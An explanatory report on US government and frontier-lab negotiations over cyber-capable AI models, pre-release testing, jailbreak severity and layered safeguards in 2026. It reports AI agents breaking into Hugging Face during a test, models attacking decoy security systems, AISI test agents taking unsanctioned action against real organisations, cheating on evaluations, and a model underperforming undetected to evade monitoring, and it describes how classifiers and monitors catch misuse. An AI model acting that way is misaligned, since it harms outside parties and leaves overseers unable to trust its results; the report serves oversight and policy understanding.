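# How the US government and frontier AI labs discuss model capabilities and jailbreaks, and when access is restricted as a result

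## The labs, the agencies and the decisions between them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its day, and a frontier lab is a company that develops such models. The American labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their newest models can read and write ordinary language and computer code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since spring 2026, US officials and the labs have negotiated over what these models can do, how easily users can get past their protections, and who may use them. Some of the talks have led to access restrictions, which limit who may use a model or which of its functions they may use. In the best-known case, Anthropic took two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline on 12 June to comply with a government directive. The suspension ended on 1 July.

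### Why one skill serves defenders and attackers

Most of these talks concern cybersecurity. Large programs contain mistakes, including some, called vulnerabilities, that let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, guesses where it will mishandle an unexpected input, builds that input and tries it. A defender then repairs the code, while an attacker keeps the flaw secret and uses it against machines that haven't been repaired. Because both do the same work until then, a lab that makes its model better at defence has usually made it better at attack. Google claims that Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced in September, can "autonomously find, validate, and patch critical software vulnerabilities", according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. An attacker also needs to find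 and validate vulnerabilities, but not to patch them.

A complete attack takes more than finding one flaw, because the intruder also has to move from machine to machine inside the network. OpenAI relied on this distinction in June when it described its new GPT-5.6 Sol as better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, by the Associated Press reporter O'Brien (2026). OpenAI has an interest in that description, and it conceded that Sol might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published in April by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate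 network. The same work would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so it matters who gets it first. Defenders who get it some weeks earlier can use that time to find and fix flaws, though the fixes help only once people install them. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Until the summer, the two companies chose the members themselves, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

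### One model in several versions

A customer who pays for a frontier model gets a trained network and the lab's safeguards, which are measures to keep users from getting harmful help. Some safeguards change the network itself, as when a lab trains it to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the network, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they flag as dangerous. A lab can leave a classifier on for one customer and switch it off for another, so it can offer guarded and less guarded versions of the same network without training a second one.

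The public version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refuses worrying cybersecurity requests, but users vetted under the company's "Trusted Access" programme may make them, Transformer explains. Anthropic gave its two versions different names, and O'Brien writes that it pitched Fable 5, the model for general users, as a safer version of Mythos. Developers frequently give government testers a third kind of version, with safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can measure what the model itself can do, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

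A jailbreak is a way of prompting the guarded version of a model that gets past its safeguards. It may give a user some of the capabilities the lab meant to reserve for vetted customers, though how much varies greatly from one jailbreak to the next. Officials and labs can therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether to allow public access to it.

### What each agency can do

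No single US agency decides these questions. The Commerce Department has the strongest tool, export control, which requires companies to get a government licence before giving certain technology to foreign persons or countries. The June directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for all users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick deals with the companies himself. O'Brien reports that Lutnick spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its efforts to meet the government's concerns had brought significant progress.

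The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the department's export controls, and much of its AI work concerns chips. In November it issued a rule to stop foreign companies from getting around the limits on chip exports by renting computing power in third countries. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, had directed and written the rule. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the rule also removed a control on the export of model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce.

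Commerce also houses the government's main testers of commercial models, the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's tasks, which include signing voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing foreign systems. The centre is meant to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. None of the listed tasks gives it the power to forbid a release. It has $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S.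 Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold three new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico, which cited unnamed sources. Neither company had confirmed it when ITPro published. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the UK institute had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so if the official described the policy correctly, it may delay foreign testing without always preventing it.

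The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also in the White House, advises the president and helps CAISSI develop its evaluation methods. It does not license exports or run its own testing centre. The Treasury usually acts through financial sanctions, but the November rule shows that its role in AI policy has grown beyond them. In July, OSTP head Michael Kratsios and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese companies of "stealing" from American labs by training on the outputs of their models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*.

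The security agencies both use the models and judge them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, got full access to an early version of Mythos around 10 June, about two months after Anthropic's first partners. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the agency still lacked clear guidance from the White House on the model. The Pentagon has leverage over Anthropic beyond that of a customer. It designated the company a national security risk after Anthropic raised ethical and safety concerns about AI in war, and Anthropic has sued.

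The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and ONCD announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the NSA wrote of a "significant threat", though this included the danger from future quantum computers (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). Days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data online. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, could not establish whether the agencies meant that research. The NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to move faster to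 quantum-resistant encryption and left its lattice-based standards unchanged.

The president's staff sit above all of these agencies, and their part in the decisions grew during the summer. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, since choosing a model's first customers is different from approving its release, and OpenAI had said in June that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. The rules for reviewing new models are hard to check from outside, because the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing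 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In October President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Bessent is a member, according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026). Its report, due within 120 days, is to recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. The task force also follows up on a voluntary accord that six technology companies had signed at the White House the week before. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement cited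 in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### From voluntary commitments to testing agreements

Cooperation between the labs and the government began in 2023, when leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would develop their models in a "safe, secure, and transparent" way. They also promised to share details with a new division of the Commerce Department, according to the Associated Press. That division, the US AI Safety Institute, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

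Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. NIST (2025) said the centre would serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. CAISI continued testing models. It renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, government experts can evaluate models before public release, study them again afterwards, and work in classified settings. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The announcement described any resulting improvements as voluntary.

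The centre's latest name comes from an order Trump signed in late September, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out that, for now, the new term covers exactly the technologies that the law already calls AI. Official documents from that autumn onwards therefore use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI", as in "SI systems" and "SI model weights".

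### Events from April to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic gives Mythos to selected partners through Project Glasswing | CNBC |
| April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 and reserves risky cyber requests for vetted users | Transformer |
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary government review of frontier models before release | O'Brien |
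| About 10 June | CISA gets full access to Mythos Preview | DiMolfetta |
| 12 June | Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a Commerce Department directive | O'Brien |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration | O'Brien |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers | O'Brien |
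| 1 July | The suspension of Fable 5 ends | |
| Mid-July | The White House launches a clearinghouse with companies for cyber vulnerabilities | CNBC |
| July | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Transformer |
| July | Chris Fall resigns as head of CAISI after three months | Transformer |
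| August | The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework | CBS News |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only | ITPro |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | ITPro |
| Late September | Trump orders agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" | TechRadar |
| 29 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) sign the White House accord | CBS News |
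| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, at first for US government testers and a small trusted group | Digital Trends |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Riley |
| 8 November | The press reports that officials at CAISSI have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Associated Press |
| 15 November | BIS issues its rule on remote access to advanced chips | BIS |
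| 19 November | The BIS rule takes effect and ends the export control on model weights | Holland & Knight |
| About the end of November | Anthropic publishes its theoretical results on lattice cryptography | Matishak and Martin |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and ONCD announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption | Matishak and Martin |
| 3 December | The task force and the accord's signatories set dates for audits and internal controls | Reuters |

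## How a dangerous capability is tested and reported to the government

### Capability, willingness and risk

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, given suitable tools and access, that would help cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this for cybersecurity using the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling risky models. A model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

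The definition doesn't cover whether the model would do any of this. A lab can train a model to refuse a request without removing the skill needed to fulfil it, so testers measure willingness separately. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then added decoys to the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra, though less willing to misuse its skills, was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws.

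The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims through software they rely on. The 0% result in OpenAI's decoy test is weak evidence about how Astra behaves in other situations, because OpenAI modelled the test on a single incident that it had strong reason to train against.

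The risk of harm depends on the model, who can use it, how well the safeguards work, how well the targets are defended, and how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have. A lab that keeps a capable model in-house removes most of the risk from malicious customers, but the model may still do damage on its own, including during testing. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation its agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an analysis of why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests.

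### What happens in a pre-release test

Government testing before a model's release begins with a voluntary agreement between the lab and CAISI. The lab gives testers access to the model and may also share information about its training data, its own test results and the design of its safeguards. This information helps testers notice what they have missed and check the lab's claims, but a leak would give competitors the lab's trade secrets. Some outside reviewers have had more than 20 working days with a model. Others have had less than a week, which is short because testers often have to fix a test and rerun it before they can trust the result.

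Testers measure hacking skills by connecting the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands on a computer and use the results to choose what to do next. They usually begin with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

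The score also depends on how long the testers let the model work, which they measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For one set of hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an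 expert at least eight hours, so the tasks can no longer be used to measure how much further a model could go.

Testers run these tests with the safeguards off where they can. If a model refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether it could have done the task. A user with a jailbreak, a vetted customer or a thief with a copy of the model may never get that refusal, so officials who want to know the worst case need results that show the most the model can do.

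To measure protection, the testers switch the safeguards back on and try to get the same help from the version that the public will use. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures cover only the refusals that OpenAI trained into the models. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts, so an official can't infer from Astra's remaining 8.5% how many attacks would succeed in practice. OpenAI's published exploit scores for Astra don't describe the public version either, because OpenAI measured them with the wider access it plans to give defenders.

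A high score is better evidence than a low one, because a model that broke into a system without cheating can evidently do so. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and testers who check only the final answer may miss it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that evaluators have to examine every step an agent took. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also mean that the testers allowed too few tokens or gave it poor tools, or that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to underperform, so the finding doesn't show that Astra tends to do it unprompted, but it still weakens any assurance that rests on a model having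 failed a test.

CAISI shares its work with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. According to NIST, evaluators from those agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. It is less clear what officials do with the results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra had gone through the "standard testing process together with the government" and that the government had asked for no changes. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports his remark and expresses doubt that the testers understood what was going on. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the government asked for no changes because none were needed or because the testers lacked the means to find problems.

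### The 32-step network attack

Capture-the-flag exercises test skills one at a time, but an intruder in a company's network has to combine dozens of them. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack mentioned earlier, in which the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take programs apart to see how they work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine groups, which allows a model that doesn't finish to get credit for how far it got. The model uses Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

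In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model and reported in May that it had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same chance of success, a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved is that it also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the test didn't show how well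 it could attack the industrial part.

AISI notes that a newer checkpoint of the same model can change the estimate of what frontier models can do. This is a problem for any government that tests models before release, because if the lab keeps training a model after handing over a copy, officials may have tested a weaker version than the one customers get.

The simulation also makes the attacker's work easier. The model starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to obtain, and the designers have planted the flaws it needs. AISI acknowledges that its networks have no staff watching for intruders and none of the software that companies use to detect them, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. An attacker who succeeds 3 times in 10 has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but on a watched network the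 first failure may alert the defenders and end the attack.

Success also depends on which weaknesses the designers choose. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, took over two simulated networks when nobody defended them. One network had 30 machines, some with factory-set passwords and some that shared a password. Yet Opus 4.6 had never finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests. An official who hears that a model "took over a corporate network" therefore needs to know which network it was and who, if anyone, was defending it.

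AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Even this limited finding gave officials a reason to care who could use the model, because many organisations have such networks. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and it plans to add live monitoring and defenders to its simulations.

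### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before AISI had published anything. It presented the model as too dangerous for general release and limited access to selected partners under Project Glasswing. It backed the project, which it said would "secure the world's most critical software", with more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*.

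Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises its power, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. The benchmark results weaken any claim that Mythos Preview was unique. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about capability, because OpenAI let only vetted users make risky requests of GPT-5.5. A highly capable model may do little harm while its safeguards hold, and only a few weeks had passed since the launch.

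AISI was better placed than Anthropic or its critics to judge whether Mythos was a real advance. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI had run the same kinds of test since 2023 and could compare Mythos directly with earlier systems. AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance, but by the end of April AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could complete the same attack. Holding back a model gives defenders a head start only until another lab has a comparable one, which in this case took a few weeks.

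Newer versions followed while the first was still restricted. In May, AISI's results for the later checkpoint led to reports that a model already withheld from the public had become even more capable (e.g., Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which improved modestly on the cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

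### OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra before it had finished testing the model. On 7 August it wrote that, after a few days of internal tests, it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below. OpenAI didn't claim that Astra had Critical capabilities, but it tightened its controls because it lacked the evidence to show that Astra didn't. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements, set up automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions, and promised to test Astra's capabilities with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

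On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Known flaws may have appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this test too. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

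Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the full definition, which requires success against "many" critical systems without human help. OpenAI's announcement describes only one browser and one operating system and gives few details of what the experts contributed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the outside security firm Irregular, found that Astra could consistently exploit high-impact flaws in a range of targets and concluded that it could pose a meaningful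 risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On evasion, Astra scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%.

The two evaluations may have used different targets, and Irregular's doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, but it does mean officials shouldn't read "Critical" as proof that Astra can break into anything. The difference may matter less than it seems for decisions about access, because a lab already has good reason to restrict a model that reliably exploits serious flaws in less protected systems.

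OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with some functions restricted, whereas Anthropic had held back all of Mythos Preview. The standard version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing sample attacks that prove a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave those functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for security work. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

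OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake ordinary users' legitimate activity for misuse, and might slow, pause or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review a flagged action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. A long overnight job is more likely to be interrupted than a short question, and it also looks more like a real attack.

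OpenAI kept to this approach in November, when it limited GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to approved security customers. PYMNTS reported that the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

### Who in Washington can judge the results

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves when to give a warning. A government that doesn't want to depend on labs' decisions needs people who can check a lab's claims and spot dangers the lab has missed or kept quiet about. In the United States, this is mainly the job of CAISI, now CAISSI.

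AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's $10 million a year at roughly one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, with AISI having almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. CAISI does have respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. That is an imperfect measure, since CAISI can work in classified settings and a lab couldn't publish what it learned there.

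The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him four days later over his ties to the company, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By November it still hadn't named one, and Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST at the end of June, was also running the centre.

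The centre has also largely stopped publishing its findings. Transformer reports that the administration halted the publication of its model assessments in June, and AP reports that members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. A joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out in July, and it found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. But no American assessment of Astra had been published when it reached customers in September.

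The centre also had little say in the summer's largest decisions. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's models, and his staff seem to have tested Fable five days before it went offline. But Transformer concludes that their evaluations had little influence on the outcome, and attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president.

In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to OSTP head Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* quotes a White House official as saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to the decisions. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to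 help manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

The June decision gives supporters of the arrangement a serious case, because it suggests that good testing is of little use if decision-makers don't hear the results or don't trust them. Cairncross and Kratsios take part in the decisions on frontier models, so a tester who reports to them can explain what a score means before they act on it. Some also expect closeness to the president to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

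Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, or let politics decide questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Burns's removal gives this fear some basis, because the administration had already let its view of one lab affect who ran the centre. An official might play down a danger in a favoured company's model, or exaggerate one in the model of a company the White House dislikes. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

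The centre's staff could brief the White House without losing their independence, because they could still publish their own findings. The harm comes from reporting informally and no longer publishing. If the testers find a serious danger and officials play it down, or the testers find little danger and officials exaggerate it, nobody outside the government has a document to check the official account against. Publishing a short summary of each test, without the sensitive details, would address much of the criticism and still let the centre advise officials as they make decisions.

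Private evaluators could fill part of the gap, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted them. But AP notes that the labs can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said that the government doesn't intend to wait for companies to report that they have done their work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. Officials would still need their own technical staff to verify it.

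### The dispute over British access

The British institute, AISI, has much of the capacity that the American one lacks. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems since it was founded in 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to share research and access to models, and for a time they tested models together. By the end of 2024 they had jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

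The National Cyber Director's office reportedly made a request in September 2026 that would give the two institutes access to new models one after the other. Politico's sources said US officials wanted to review the models before any international partner saw them. A senior official defended the practice on the grounds that "they're American companies". ITPro reported that Anthropic had twice within a month not submitted a new model to the institute.

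The official left out some arguments for the American position. A government may reasonably want to be the first to learn what a domestic company's product can do to the government's own networks, especially if the findings might lead it to restrict exports. Giving a model without safeguards to more testers also creates more places where it could leak or escape, and AISI's accident shows that even a skilled institute can lose control of its agents.

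But waiting for the US review takes time and could deprive labs of a useful second opinion. AISI has found weaknesses in American models that their makers thought worth publishing, and a lab can fix such weaknesses more easily before release. If the US review takes up most of the days before a launch, AISI may get the model too late to help. The wait would matter little if the American testers worked quickly and then passed the model on, but a centre with $10 million and an acting director may struggle to do so when three new models arrive on the same day. Both governments could avoid the delay by testing at the same time, as they did in 2024, with an agreement that American officials see the results first.

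## What a jailbreak is and why no safeguard stops all of them

Jailbreaks vary in severity, so an official who hears that somebody has jailbroken a model doesn't know whether to worry. The user may have got help with a harmless bug, which the lab's safeguards would have blocked out of caution, or may have found a technique that defeats the protection against a whole class of attacks. Government testers look for both kinds when they attack a lab's safeguards, so it matters which kind they found and how long it took.

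### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three kinds by what they unblock. Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor that must not reveal the answers to next week's exam. As a precaution, the school also blocks practice questions that closely resemble the exam.

A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests that the lab blocked as a precaution, or sometimes requests whose purpose is ambiguous. In the school analogy, a pupil gets the tutor to solve one of the blocked practice questions. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific behaviour that the lab meant to prevent. The pupil gets the answer to question 7 of the exam, but the same trick fails on question 8. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, so the pupil can get the answer to any question on the exam.

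Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far minor, including the one from Amazon that had led to the export control. This is hard to reconcile with what the British institute AISI found before the launch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get answers to questions about offensive cybersecurity, in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts exploitation among the activities with a high potential for harm. Anthropic may have meant only the jailbreaks reported after the launch.

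Labs and testers also disagree about when a jailbreak is universal. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reserves the word for a technique that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI uses it for any technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. A technique that worked on eight out of ten requests in one field would be universal for FAR.AI but arguably not for Anthropic. A technique may also work when testers ask for single answers but fail on long tasks in which the model uses tools. A lab's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the lab explains which definition and which tasks the claim covers.

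### How the layers work together

Labs expect each safeguard to fail sometimes, so they use several at once. The first is refusal training. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that would clearly help someone spread malware or steal passwords.

Classifiers come next, usually in two stages. In Fable 5, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the numbers the network computes as it processes each conversation. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI's version starts with a fast classifier that checks whether the subject is cybersecurity. If it is, a second model identifies the kind of threat the answer might serve and blocks high-risk answers. Using two stages saves time and computing power because only part of the traffic needs the slower check.

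Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. They took 27 turns on average to do so, which means a model may work on a forbidden task for a while before the classifiers stop it. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these runs, so the result measures their ordinary coverage and is poor evidence of how well they resist attack.

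A lab can detect some misuse only by looking at many conversations together, because each request seems innocent on its own. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The records can help it recognise new jailbreaks and find harmless requests that its classifiers block by mistake. Customers give up some privacy as a result. Anthropic has promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

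The last layer is action against accounts. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may watch it more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. A business that resells the model can attach an identifier to each customer, so that OpenAI can act against one of them without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement by account is imprecise, since the monitors may flag security professionals doing legitimate work.

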